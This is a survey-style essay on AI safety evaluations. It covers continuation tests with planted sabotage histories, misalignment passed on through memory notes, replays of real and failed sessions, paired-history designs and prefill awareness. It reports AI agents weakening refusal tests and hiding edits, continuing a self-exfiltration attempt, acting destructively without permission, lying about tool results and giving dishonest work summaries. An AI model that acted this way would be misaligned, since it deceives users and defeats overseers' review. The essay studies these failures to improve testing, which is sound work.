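GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Disclosure was much rarer. Claude Opus 4.5 disclosed the misconduct most often, in about 48% of cases, and most models did so in fewer than 10%. Haiku 4.5 disclosed it in 38% of cases, so in at least 54% it neither continued the misconduct nor mentioned it. For Sonnet 4.5, that share was at least 59%. Most of these replies would leave an employer unaware of the misconduct, although the model might have disclosed it a few steps later.

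Newer models scored higher than older ones, and release date predicted scores better than size did. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more inclined to return to good behaviour, or better at recognising misconduct, planted text or tests. The test is meant to measure only the first of these. Better recognition of misconduct probably doesn't fully explain the results, since the small Haiku 4.5 beat the larger but slightly older Sonnet 4.5. The researchers credit Haiku's more recent safety training. But training on similar transcripts would also raise the score, as it did for models trained to abandon planted unsafe reasoning.

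The researchers also argue that a good score should be hard to fake. To pass every time, a misaligned model would have to tell planted misconduct from its own, confess reliably to the planted misconduct, and never confess to its own. How hard this is depends on how well models recognise planted text. The argument also applies only to a model that schemes consistently. A model that misbehaves occasionally, without any plan to pass tests, could score well without meeting any of these conditions.

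The rates from the single-step test are higher than the institute's, but the two aren't comparable because they cover different models and kinds of misconduct and were graded differently. The single-step grader could mark a reply as misaligned for reasoning that put hidden goals first, even if the model did nothing harmful, whereas the institute counts active continuation.

### Where the history stops and how open it is

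A continuation rate also depends on how much of the sabotage is already done when the model takes over. Suppose the coding agent decides at step 4 to weaken the refusal test, edits it at step 9 and leaves the edit out of its summary at step 15. If the history stops after step 4, the model inherits only an intention and would have to commit the first harmful act itself, which is close to starting the sabotage. If it stops after step 9, the test is already weakened and the model has to decide whether to undo the edit. If it stops after step 15, little is left to do, and a model that goes along with the sabotage may only need to submit the work. A grader who looks for *active* continuation will often find none in this last case, even if the outcome is bad.

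The institute cuts its trajectories at various points, so its 7% averages over situations like these. A separate rate for each stage would be more informative. The single-step test avoids some of this mixing by always stopping just before a message that contained misconduct in the original, so the next step always offers an opportunity for it. A cut before a routine command would produce fewer continuations of the misconduct because the model had nothing harmful to do next. But cutting in the last quarter means the model has already read a long record of misconduct, which could make the pattern harder to break or easier to notice.

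It also matters whether the planted history states the agent's intent. Some of the institute's histories contain reasoning about sabotage, while others may contain only the actions. If the agent's reasoning includes "raise the limit, nobody will check", the model will almost certainly notice the problem, so the test shows how it responds to sabotage it knows about. If the history contains only an edit from 1% to 5%, the model first has to work out that something is wrong. An honest but inattentive model could do well when the intent is stated and badly when it isn't, while an attentive model that tends to finish what it has started could do the reverse. Stated intent also looks more like fiction, which may lead the model to realize it is being tested.

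### Tendency, role or oversight

A model that continues planted sabotage may be prone to sabotage in a way that ordinary tests miss. It may instead be continuing the role set by its history, or it may not have recognized the earlier steps as sabotage.

The role-play objection is that a continuation test mostly measures how well a model stays in character. Language models learn to continue text, and a story about a saboteur plausibly continues with more sabotage. Wang and colleagues recount that Anthropic saw something like this in Claude Opus 4. Once the model believed it had begun to copy itself out of the company's systems, it generally continued. Anthropic called this a form of "over-deference to its user", where the user was an earlier instance of the model.

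Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, tested more directly whether models stay consistent with past actions. He wrote 100 short scenarios, each with three harmful past actions and a choice of four next ones, two safe and two harmful. In one, the past actions are joining a chat about leaked exam papers, buying a paper and using it to plan revision. The options for the next action include telling the instructor and quietly continuing to use the paper. He gave the scenarios to 17 models, with their reasoning switched off wherever possible.

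Under a neutral instruction, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose a harmful action. When one added sentence required them to stay consistent with the strategy in the history, they chose a harmful action in 91% to 98% of scenarios. With the same sentence but three *safe* past actions, no model chose a harmful action more than 8% of the time, so the sentence alone didn't cause the increase.

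These models almost always kept up a bad role when instructed to be consistent, but they didn't do so without that instruction. This is some evidence against the role-play objection, though the experiment differs greatly from an agent at work. The history was listed in the user's message rather than recorded in the model's own turns. The model also chose from four options, two of them plainly decent, whereas an agent in the middle of a coding job isn't given a list of options. Not every model resisted. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose a harmful action in 76% of scenarios under the neutral instruction, although this fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado reordered the options.

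This result matters for continuation tests because developers often tell agents to follow the existing plan or match earlier work. One such sentence in the standing instructions could raise the continuation rate from near zero to near 100%, so evaluators should publish those instructions with the rate.

Two changes to the planted history would help separate the three explanations. One replaces the sabotage with harmless rule-breaking of the same length and secrecy. For example, the user has asked the coding agent to keep the old test names, but it has been renaming the tests and reasoning that nobody will check. The other keeps the sabotage and adds a tool result that makes the harm explicit, such as a warning that models which comply with harmful requests will now pass.

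| If the model continued because of | Continuation after harmless rule-breaking | Continuation after a plain warning |
|---|---|---|
| A tendency to sabotage | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Consistency with a role | Stays about the same or rises | Stays about the same |
| Failure to notice | Stays about the same | Falls |

A model that continues misconduct for the sake of consistency could do so at a higher rate after harmless rule-breaking, because safety training no longer holds it back. Real continuations probably have mixed causes, so the rates may change less than a single cause would predict. The warning could also make a model suspect a test. Attributing the history to another agent, though apparently a simpler control, wouldn't show whether the model had been playing a role or had failed to notice the misconduct. Tsui found that models correct errors more readily outside their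 own text, so a fall in the rate could mean either that the model had dropped a role or that it was reading more carefully.

### Inherited work

Knowing which explanation is right matters less for predicting what happens when agents inherit one another's work, because a model that finishes someone else's sabotage does the same damage whether it shares the aim, plays along or fails to notice the problem. The institute mainly justifies the test by pointing to such handovers.

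Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that ambitious long-term goals tend to spread, because an agent with such a goal gains from having more agents work towards it and can recruit them through shared context. It also argues that spread during deployment is the most plausible way for current AIs to become consistently hostile, though still quite unlikely because these AIs are too unreliable.

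UK AISI's second, more tentative reason for the test is that models that continue sabotage may also be more likely to start it in situations its unprompted test doesn't cover. UK AISI says it is unclear how the two are related and is still studying this. Anthropic likewise warns in its card that the test is not a direct proxy for behaviour in deployment.

The best planted histories for the inheritance argument would come from models that actually misbehaved. The institute used histories from a model assigned to write sabotage and presented them to the tested model as its own work. In a real handover, the history might not state the earlier model's intent, and the new model might know that another model wrote it.

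### Summaries, memory, repositories and messages

An agent can also inherit misconduct without receiving the full trajectory. In 2026 a researcher working with members of the institute's team proposed extending the continuation test to summaries of earlier work, memory files, shared code repositories, messages between agents and web pages. In a repository, for instance, a misaligned agent could leave to-do notes that each look harmless but together weaken a monitor. The proposal also covers how many handovers misconduct can survive and whether a model that picks it up returns to normal afterwards. The only reported result is that models sometimes continued the misconduct in preliminary runs, and the full results don't seem to be out yet.

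Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested two of these channels in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, running pairs of sessions in 20 scenarios. The agent in the first session had instructions that made it misaligned but lacked the means to act on its goal. The second agent, usually the same model, had neutral instructions and an unrelated task, and it inherited only the first agent's memory. A run counted as a success if the first agent wrote its goal down and the second carried it out.

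This happened in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions stated the goal, in 18% when they described only its values, and in none when they were neutral, so the behavior depended on the inherited note. These rates show what is possible rather than typical, because the researchers searched for the first-session instructions that worked best for each model and scenario.

On one set of 156 pairings of model and scenario, the success rate was 71% when memory carried over but 11% when only ordinary files did. The software loads memory into every session automatically, but the second agent has to find and open a file. The researchers didn't search again for the best instructions in the file version, which may account for some of the gap.

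The second agents mostly don't seem to have adopted the goal. They attempted the harmful action in 72% of runs when the situation suited it, but also in 32% when it didn't, for example when a detector was still active. An agent that shared the goal would have waited for a better moment, so many of these agents were probably just following the note. They could have found the evidence against the action, but may have seen no need to check a note from their own memory.

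Das and colleagues also tested how long an inherited goal lasts by running up to 100 unrelated sessions between the first agent and the second. In five of the eight cases where memory grew substantially, the second agent acted on the note about as often at the end as at the start. The effect faded in the three cases with the most harmful goals. In two of those, an intermediate agent recognised the note as suspicious, and in one of the two it also left a warning in memory for later sessions.

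The proposal treats continuation from a full trajectory as an upper bound on how far misconduct spreads. These results give some reason to doubt this, because an agent can treat a short note as an instruction, while a long history gives it more chances to notice that something is wrong. Only a test that conveys the same misconduct through each channel could show which channel has the strongest effect.

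Summaries can also change an agent's behaviour when its history contains no misconduct. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) examines a coding session that nobody had arranged to go wrong. When the software condensed the agent's context, it dropped one of the agent's earlier decisions, and the agent behaved differently as a result. If that decision had been to leave the safety tests alone, the agent might have weakened one in the next session, even with no bad intent in its history. An evaluator who plants misconduct in a summary should therefore also condense a history without misconduct in the same way, to see how much of the change comes from the summary itself.

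## Replayed transcripts and histories changed in one respect

The sabotage histories in these tests were synthetic, but evaluators can also start from real sessions. In a replay, they cut the transcript of a session at some point and have the tested model produce the next part. The users, files and faults in the history are real, even if an older model did the work.

A transcript is an incomplete record of a session, however, and a replay can lose several things:

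- Hidden reasoning. Products often delete or encrypt it.
- File contents. The log contains only the parts of files that the agent printed. If the tested model opens another file, the evaluator has to supply it as it was that day.
- Live tool results. A web search or a list of running jobs gives a different answer a month later.
- Formatting. A log may shorten long outputs, for instance, and a model may notice such changes.

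How much this matters depends on what the model has to do next. A model needs little beyond the conversation to answer a question about grammar, but a coding agent needs the repository to issue its next command.

### Regenerating real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, compares how models behaved in replayed conversations with how they behaved after release. The researchers picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had a newer model write the next reply. An automatic grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Once the newer model was in use, the same grader checked its real conversations. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its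 models.

Because the sample is random, common states appear in it more often than rare ones. The share of bad replies therefore directly estimates the overall rate, unlike a continuation rate from hand-picked states. However, the sample comes from the old model's conversations, and people may bring different tasks to a new one.

These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, made by having it continue conversations with GPT-5.2. The figures are incidents per 100,000 replies.

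| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning says is untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser to do a calculation but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error in the set.

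Across three releases, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecast of no change would also correlate well with the outcomes because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes. On the scoring rule they had chosen in advance, these forecasts were on average no better than the no-change forecast. Replay did better on the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer than the no-change forecast on 8 of them. It also predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 such changes in disallowed content over the three releases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts got 7 right.

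They also separated two sources of error by having GPT-5.4 continue both its own recorded conversations and GPT-5.2's. When GPT-5.4 continued its own conversations, any difference from its behaviour in real use must have come from the replay set-up. Any difference between its replies to the two sets came from starting with another model's history. The replay set-up caused the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers mainly blame software that generated replies differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed it.

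For ordinary chats, another model's history did less harm than an unfaithful replay. This is encouraging for replay in general, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related and do similar work. A history of sabotage by an unrelated model is much less like anything the tested model would write.

#### Whether models take a replay for a test

Replays of real conversations look almost as real to GPT-5.2 as the originals. When it classified whole transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each conventional test in the study. GPT-5.2's own reasoning showed awareness of an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones, compared with 27% of cases in a suite of tests for scheming.

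This part of the study had GPT-5.2 continue its own conversations, so it didn't test whether a new model would notice that an older one had written the earlier replies. Adding something unusual to the transcript, such as a convenient chance to cheat, may also remove the realism that makes replay useful.

#### Replaying agents

An agent's next step may depend on files and services that have changed since the original session. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems could cause the damage evaluators are trying to forecast, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tool results. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool calls with their results, and read-only versions of online services. It could also run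 commands in the copied code.

A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had none of these aids and in 49.5% when it had all of them, about the rate expected from guessing. The test used only sessions for which OpenAI had saved the full state of the code, and few outside evaluators have such records.

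Outsiders can replay public conversations more easily, since a transcript that ends with a user's message doesn't break the rules against half-written answers. The researchers tried this with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. Random replays, like ordinary tests, will miss very rare failures.

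### Rerunning sessions that went wrong

Evaluators who want to study rare failures usually select recorded sessions in which one occurred. For its Mythos Preview card, Anthropic found internal Claude Code sessions in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had acted destructively, for instance by deleting files, killing jobs or forcing changes to a code repository without explicit permission. Staff cut each transcript just before the destructive action, sampled one new action from each model, and had another model judge whether the new action was destructive.

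The researchers ran the comparison twice to check for distortion from off-policy text, once with sessions by Opus 4.6 and once with sessions by several versions of Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was less destructive both times, but how much less depended heavily on which model's sessions supplied the starting points. The comparison therefore supports ranking the two models but not estimating how much safer one is.

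Both models acted destructively in under half of the reruns. Anthropic takes this as a sign that such behaviour is abnormal, but the way it selected the sessions makes the rate hard to interpret. Suppose that a model encounters many situations equally often and acts destructively in situation s with probability rₛ. A search for destructive sessions finds each situation in proportion to rₛ, so the expected rate when the same model runs those sessions again is

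rerun rate = Σ rₛ² / Σ rₛ

If rₛ is 1% in 90 situations and 30% in 10 others, the model acts destructively 3.9% of the time overall but 23% of the time in reruns. The rerun rate is never lower than the overall rate, so a rerun rate under 50% shows only that the overall rate is also under 50%.

The same selection puts a model at a disadvantage in sessions taken from its own failures, because they overrepresent situations where it tends to go wrong. Mythos Preview's lead is therefore more convincing in its own sessions than in those from Opus 4.6. However, some of its own sessions came from earlier versions of Mythos Preview, which may have had different weaknesses.

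Anthropic also tested destructive behaviour in invented situations. The model took over a difficult task partway through, with no human to ask and little time, while another model simulated the tool results. Mythos Preview acted destructively in 0.3% of these cases. This rate and the rerun rates measure different things, because every rerun starts at a point where a model had already gone wrong once.

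### Asking for an honest account of failed work

In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes a replay that tests honesty about work already done. The tested model receives a coding transcript from an earlier training run as its own history. The transcript contains clear signs of failure, such as failing tests, missing features or design decisions that nobody approved. A user then asks for a status report or a description to accompany the code change. Some requests are neutral, and others start with praise ("Looks like you did a great job!"). The model fails if it doesn't tell the user about the problems.

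The added question keeps the model from resuming the task. It also makes this an altered replay, because the original training problems did not include the question.

Anthropic chose only transcripts in which the original model had misled the user in its final summary, because it reasoned that these would tempt other models to do the same. Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 and much better than all the other Claude models tested. In a commentary on the card, the company Digital Applied (2026) reports a rate of 4.6% for the new model, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6.

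Anthropic warns that the transcripts are off-policy and shorter than those in which it has seen similar failures in real use. It still believes that a model's performance relative to other models predicts its behaviour in production, but gives no data for this. The belief would be reasonable if the artificial features changed every model's score by a similar amount, but selecting transcripts by outcome can favour some models over others. Suppose that model A misleads users in 40% of one half of the sessions and in none of the other half, while model B does the reverse. Each misleads users in 20% of sessions overall. If an evaluator keeps only the sessions in which A misled the user, A will mislead in 40% of them when it repeats them, and B will mislead in none.

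Anthropic acknowledges this problem for another test in the same card, which used questions built from cases in which Opus 4.6 made things up. It says Opus 4.6 therefore scores lower than the other models. It doesn't say which models produced the transcripts for the summary test. If they were older Claude models, the test may exaggerate how far newer ones have improved. A gap of 60 points is probably too large for selection alone to explain, but the small difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 could easily depend on which transcripts Anthropic chose. Anthropic could address this by taking failed sessions from each model, as it did for destructive actions, and reporting the results separately.

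A yes-or-no score also doesn't measure how candid an account is. In a related test, the models had to use existing code that contained a flaw or handled flawed data badly. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 noticed the problem every time. One script counted people with no recorded age as 0 years old. Opus 4.8 corrected this and told the user. Mythos 5 kept the zeros and called them a convention, though it said they made the results too low.

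Anthropic may have stopped publishing the tests on work summaries and the Claude Code reruns as separate items. Its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 has sections on three related tests of diligence but none on these two. Its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 doesn't list either test.

### Changing one fact

The praise in some of the requests raises a question that a single rate can't answer, which is whether it makes the model less honest. To find out, an evaluator can give the model the same transcript twice, once with the praise and once without. More generally, a paired design compares two histories that differ in one fact:

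effect = P(outcome | changed) − P(outcome | unchanged)

Both versions of a transcript share most of its artificial features, so subtracting one result from the other cancels much of the distortion. But if both versions reveal that the task is a test, the model may behave perfectly in both, and the measured effect will be zero even though the changed fact would matter in real use.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the coding agent hides the weakened refusal test more often when nobody will review its work. Both transcripts end just after the test run in which everything passes, with the limit at 5%. In one, the user's opening message says that a colleague will review the changes. In the other, it says that there will be no review. The evaluator samples 200 rollouts from each and counts the final reports that leave out the new limit. With invented numbers, the results might be:

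| Version | Reports that leave out the new limit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague will review the changes | 36 of 200 | 18% |
| There will be no review | 60 of 200 | 30% |

The estimated effect is 12 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one repeat to the next, is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 200) ≈ 0.042

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 8 points, so the true effect for this transcript is probably between 4 and 20 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many rollouts, or 800 from each version.

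To show that the effect holds beyond one transcript, the evaluator needs many transcripts, each in both versions, rather than more rollouts from the same one. The estimate is the average of the differences within pairs, and its standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs. Suppose there are 40 transcripts, and some tempt the model far more than others. The rates in each version have a standard deviation of 35 points, but the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of only 25. The 95% margin of error is then about 8 points. With 40 transcripts for one version and 40 unrelated ones for the other, it would be about 15.

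Changing one fact can make it contradict later parts of the transcript. If one version says a reviewer will check the work, but the agent's later reasoning includes "nobody will check", the model may react to the contradiction. The evaluator could remove the remark from both versions or choose a fact that the rest of the transcript doesn't refer to. Regenerating everything after the change would restore consistency, but the histories would then differ in many ways. The evaluator could also include a third version that rewords the original sentence without changing its meaning. If rewording alone changes the rate of the behavior being studied by 10 percentage points, a 12-point change in the version with the altered fact is weak evidence that the fact itself matters.

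### The same action in a user's turn and in the model's own

A real experiment of this kind varied who appeared to have taken an action. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate actions from 0 to 10 for correctness or risk. They presented each action i once in a user's message and once in the model's own turn, and measured the difference:

Δ(i) = r_self(i) − r_base(i)

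Here r_self is the rating when the action is in the model's turn, and r_base is the rating when it is in the user's. The models often judged the same action more leniently when it was in their own turn. In one experiment, a model had written insecure code because of instructions hidden in code comments, and it was five times as likely to approve that code when it appeared as its own work. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 when a user presented the leak, but at 0 when the leak was in its own turn. Large shifts towards severity also occurred, but five to ten times less often.

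The leniency mostly benefited bad work. GPT-5 rated code patches it had written, and the researchers measured how often it rated a randomly chosen correct patch above a randomly chosen faulty one. It did so 99% of the time when a user presented the patches, 92% when they appeared in its previous turn and 89% when it wrote and rated a patch in the same turn. Allowing a model more hidden reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias.

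As in Tsui's experiments on planted errors, moving an action to another turn changes more than its apparent author. The wording of the request changes as well, and the model may read a new proposal from a user more critically than a follow-up question. Khullar and colleagues dealt with this problem by repeating the comparison with actions that other models had written. The effect of a model recognising its own work is then a difference between two differences:

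own-work effect = average Δ for its own actions − average Δ for other models' actions

If the format of the request fully explained the bias, the two averages would be about equal. In the coding experiments, the bias was strongest when a model judged its own code and often disappeared when another model had written the code. It still appeared in some computer-use scenarios that no tested model had written, so the format probably accounts for part of it.

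Telling a model who wrote an action had little effect. When the code stayed in a user's message and only the stated author changed, average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point. An evaluator who can't write into a model's turn is therefore unlikely to reproduce the effect of doing so by quoting the text in a user's message and adding "you wrote this".

This suggests that a model may be more critical of misconduct that an evaluator plants in its history than of misconduct it committed itself. Continuation tests could then make models look more willing to correct and disclose problems than they are. The same could be true of the test of work summaries, where newer models report failures from earlier training runs. If older models produced those transcripts, the test would favor newer models in two ways, because the selection of transcripts would disadvantage the older models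 and mainly the older models would be lenient about the failures. But rating a single patch is much simpler than reporting on a long session, and Khullar and colleagues didn't test long agent tasks.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

The takeover experiment by Menon and colleagues also compares two histories, since each model managed the simulated investment fund both from the start and after GPT-4o-mini had drifted from the profit goal. The researchers calculated drift from how the agent had invested the money:

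drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total money

This score is 0 if all the money fits the goal and 1 if none does. The inherited history differed from the model's own in several ways, including its author, its reasoning and the stocks in the portfolio. A closer comparison would use two histories by GPT-4o-mini, one where it drifted and one where it kept to the goal.

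In these takeovers, each model continued the same GPT-4o-mini run ten times, so the results may not hold for other histories.

Another experiment varied the length of the inherited history. The instructions told the agent to reduce emissions for the first phase and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini completed the first phase and ten more steps before another model took over. When the first phase lasted 16 steps, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. When it lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did. A longer history of pursuing the old goal may make that goal harder to abandon, but it probably also leaves more money in the wrong stocks, which most of the models failed to sell. An evaluator could tell these explanations apart by giving models the long history with the smaller portfolio.

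How well a model obeyed its standing instructions didn't explain whether it resisted inherited drift. Menon and colleagues gave the models a profit goal in those instructions, then a user message telling them to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always kept to the profit goal. Qwen3-235B was the next most obedient, yet it readily adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift. A simple test of conflicting instructions therefore can't replace a test with an inherited history.

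The researchers also built a hospital version, in which the agent must put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while critically ill patients have a 20% chance of dying at each step. They found that the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting. Drift may also have a different cause in the hospital version, because an agent that disobeys its instructions and treats the sickest patients first may be following its own ethical training rather than the earlier agent's example.

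## Whether models recognise words they did not write

A planted-state test relies on the model treating the planted text as its own earlier work. If the model can tell that someone else wrote it, an ability researchers call prefill awareness, the test may instead measure how the model reacts to tampering.

A model's only written record of what it did is the transcript, but its earlier predictions may also help it recognise words it did not write. At every point in the text, the model computes a prediction of what comes next. The intermediate numbers in these calculations, called activations, remain available when it processes later words, so the model can detect a planted word that it was unlikely to write.

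In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models use their earlier activations to recognise words they did not write. Lindsey asked Claude models to read a sentence and give the word that came to mind, but planted a random word, such as "bread", as the answer. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 usually said the word was an accident.

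Lindsey then repeated the test, adding the pattern that represents "bread" to the model's activations on the sentence before the planted word. The text stayed the same, but the model accepted the word more often and invented a reason for having said it. Lindsey also added the pattern for an unrelated word, to control for the disturbance itself. Adding the "bread" pattern after the planted word, during the follow-up question, didn't have the same effect. The model's answer therefore depends partly on what it was computing before the word appeared, and not only on whether the word seems plausible in retrospect.

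The experiment covered 50 pairs of sentences and words, and Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable. The experiment also implies that a model can detect only text it was unlikely to write. It should therefore miss planted text that resembles what it would have written, and it may deny writing an unusual word that it did produce. A model cannot distinguish an exact copy of a session from the original, because both produce the same activations.

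### A test on matters of taste

Misconduct is a poor subject for measuring prefill awareness. A model that stops after the planted words "I want to take over the world because" may simply be refusing to continue something harmful. Political opinions cause a similar problem, because a model may reason that an assistant like itself wouldn't hold them. Wang and colleagues therefore used everyday choices, such as tea or coffee. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept it for a model only if it chose the same option every time. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 questions left, and eight models had enough for the study.

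The researchers then planted text in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or in a complete earlier turn. For each question, one text argued against the model's preference and another argued for it, as a control to check whether the model was noticing planted text or only an opinion it didn't share. The main results come from the opposing texts, which the tested model had itself written in a separate conversation when instructed to argue for a given option.

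The study measures detection and resistance. Detection means that the model answers "not me" when later asked whether any of its earlier text was inserted. It must answer at once, without reasoning. Resistance means that its final choice differs from the one the planted text supported, whether or not it comments on the text.

A raw detection rate can mislead, since a model that always says "not me" would catch every planted text. Balanced accuracy corrects for this:

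balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of planted texts disowned + share of genuine texts claimed)

The score averages accuracy on planted text and on the model's own text, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, as does one that guesses. Opus 4.5 disowned about 35% of planted reasoning and none of its own text, which gives ½ × (35% + 100%) = 67.5%, close to the reported 67.6%. Despite this score, the model missed about two thirds of the planted texts. It resisted the planted reasoning in 48.6% of cases.

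Detection varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disowned 89% of planted reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open-weight models disowned almost none. Detection also varied with where the text was planted. Opus 4.5 disowned about 35% of planted openings but only 9% of planted earlier turns.

The wording of the question mattered as much. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, it identified 95% of planted reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 96%, so it can't have rejected more than 8% of its own text as not its own. It did worse in every case with a question that didn't mention tampering than with the standard one. The same model can therefore seem almost unable to recognise planted text, or almost perfect at it, on the same kind of text. Neither figure measures how often it noticed the planted text without being asked, while it was continuing the task.

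### Why detection and resistance come apart

Opus 4.5 often did one without the other:

| Planted text | Disowned but followed | Abandoned but not disowned |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

These figures imply that the model both detected and resisted planted reasoning in about 24% of cases, and did neither in 40%. If detection and resistance were unrelated, it would have done both in about 17% of cases (35% of 48.6%), so the two are loosely linked. Part of the link may exist because resisting makes detection easier. The model is asked about tampering after it has finished, and if it dropped the planted view, it can see the contradiction. In one case the planted reasoning leaned towards saltwater, but the model answered "freshwater" and then cited the mismatch as evidence of tampering.

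Detection and resistance depend on different features of the text. To test the effect of style, Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the planted passages without changing the argument. They report the results as odds ratios, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Rephrasing multiplied the odds that Opus 4.5 disowned a passage by about 4.7, enough to raise a 10% rate to 34%. Those odds rose by a factor of only 1.7 when the passage argued against the model's preference. Such a conflict multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, while rephrasing made almost no difference to them after adjusting for differences between questions. The other two Claude models showed the same pattern. For Gemini 3 Flash, rephrasing had no effect on the detection rate, but a conflict with the model's preference had a clear effect.

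The factor of 32 is partly to be expected, because a model has little reason to resist planted text that argues for the option it already favours. Better evidence comes from questions on which Opus 4.5 was less consistent across the seven wordings. It followed planted text more readily on those questions, but was no better or worse at detecting it. A model can thus return to its usual answer just because it still prefers that answer, without recognising that it did not write the planted text.

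This also happens when more is at stake. The researchers tested 331 more questions on power-seeking, deception and everyday morality. On these, Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of planted reasoning, up from 49%, but its balanced accuracy at detecting it fell from 67% to 53%, close to chance. In one case the planted answer was that waking a niece for school was morally wrong. The model reversed it and said its first response was "overthinking it to an absurd degree". In the 493 continuations that resisted the planted text, the model almost never denied writing it. Instead, it blamed the question or treated the text as its own mistake. This is good news for evaluators, because continuation tests are meant to measure whether a model corrects what it takes to be its own errors.

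The reasons models give for disowning text are a poor guide to how they detect text they didn't write. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had disowned planted reasoning, it cited unusual structure 97% of the time, mainly the visible thinking block. But answers it had written itself could contain the same kind of block, and it disowned none of them in the main test.

Results with extreme styles show that a low detection rate doesn't always mean a model is unable to recognise text it didn't write. Gemma 3 27B flagged as not its own 1% of passages in all capitals, 33% in pirate dialect and 96% in a cutesy internet style full of stutters. DeepSeek V3 stayed below 8% even with these styles. Such styles may also draw a model into role-play, so these rates aren't comparable with the others.

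### Disowned agent histories

Wang and colleagues also asked about authorship in their single-step misconduct test, and Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of the histories. They could not measure how often it would wrongly deny writing its own, because they had no egregious misconduct by Opus 4.5 to show it. If that rate were also 88%, the result would not be evidence that the model recognises words it did not write.

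Other results from the same study make that a serious possibility. The researchers collected harmless transcripts from six models and asked each model whether it had written them. The transcripts came from coding problems, from ordinary chats and from harmless versions of the misconduct tasks. These are the balanced accuracies under a question much like the one in the misconduct test:

| Model | Coding | Chats | Harmless versions of the misconduct tasks |
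|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 52% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 50% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 52% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 74% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 50% | 53% |

On the harmless versions of the misconduct tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 50%, so it couldn't tell its own work from that of other companies' models. It may have disowned nearly everything, in which case the 88% reflects a habit of saying "not me". Or it may have claimed nearly everything, in which case the misconduct itself probably led it to disown the histories. In either case, the 88% wouldn't show that it recognises its own work. It does have some ability to do so, however, since its score rose to 73% when the question explained how planting works and what clues to look for.

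Opus 4.6 shows how far a habit can go. It disowned almost all the coding transcripts, including most of its own successful ones.

#### Success and formatting as clues

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim coding work as their own when it had succeeded. After reading a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini wrote that it remembered "the whole thinking process" and described the steps as its own. It confused who did the work with who deserves credit for it. A model with this bias would also tend to disown misconduct, whether or not it was responsible.

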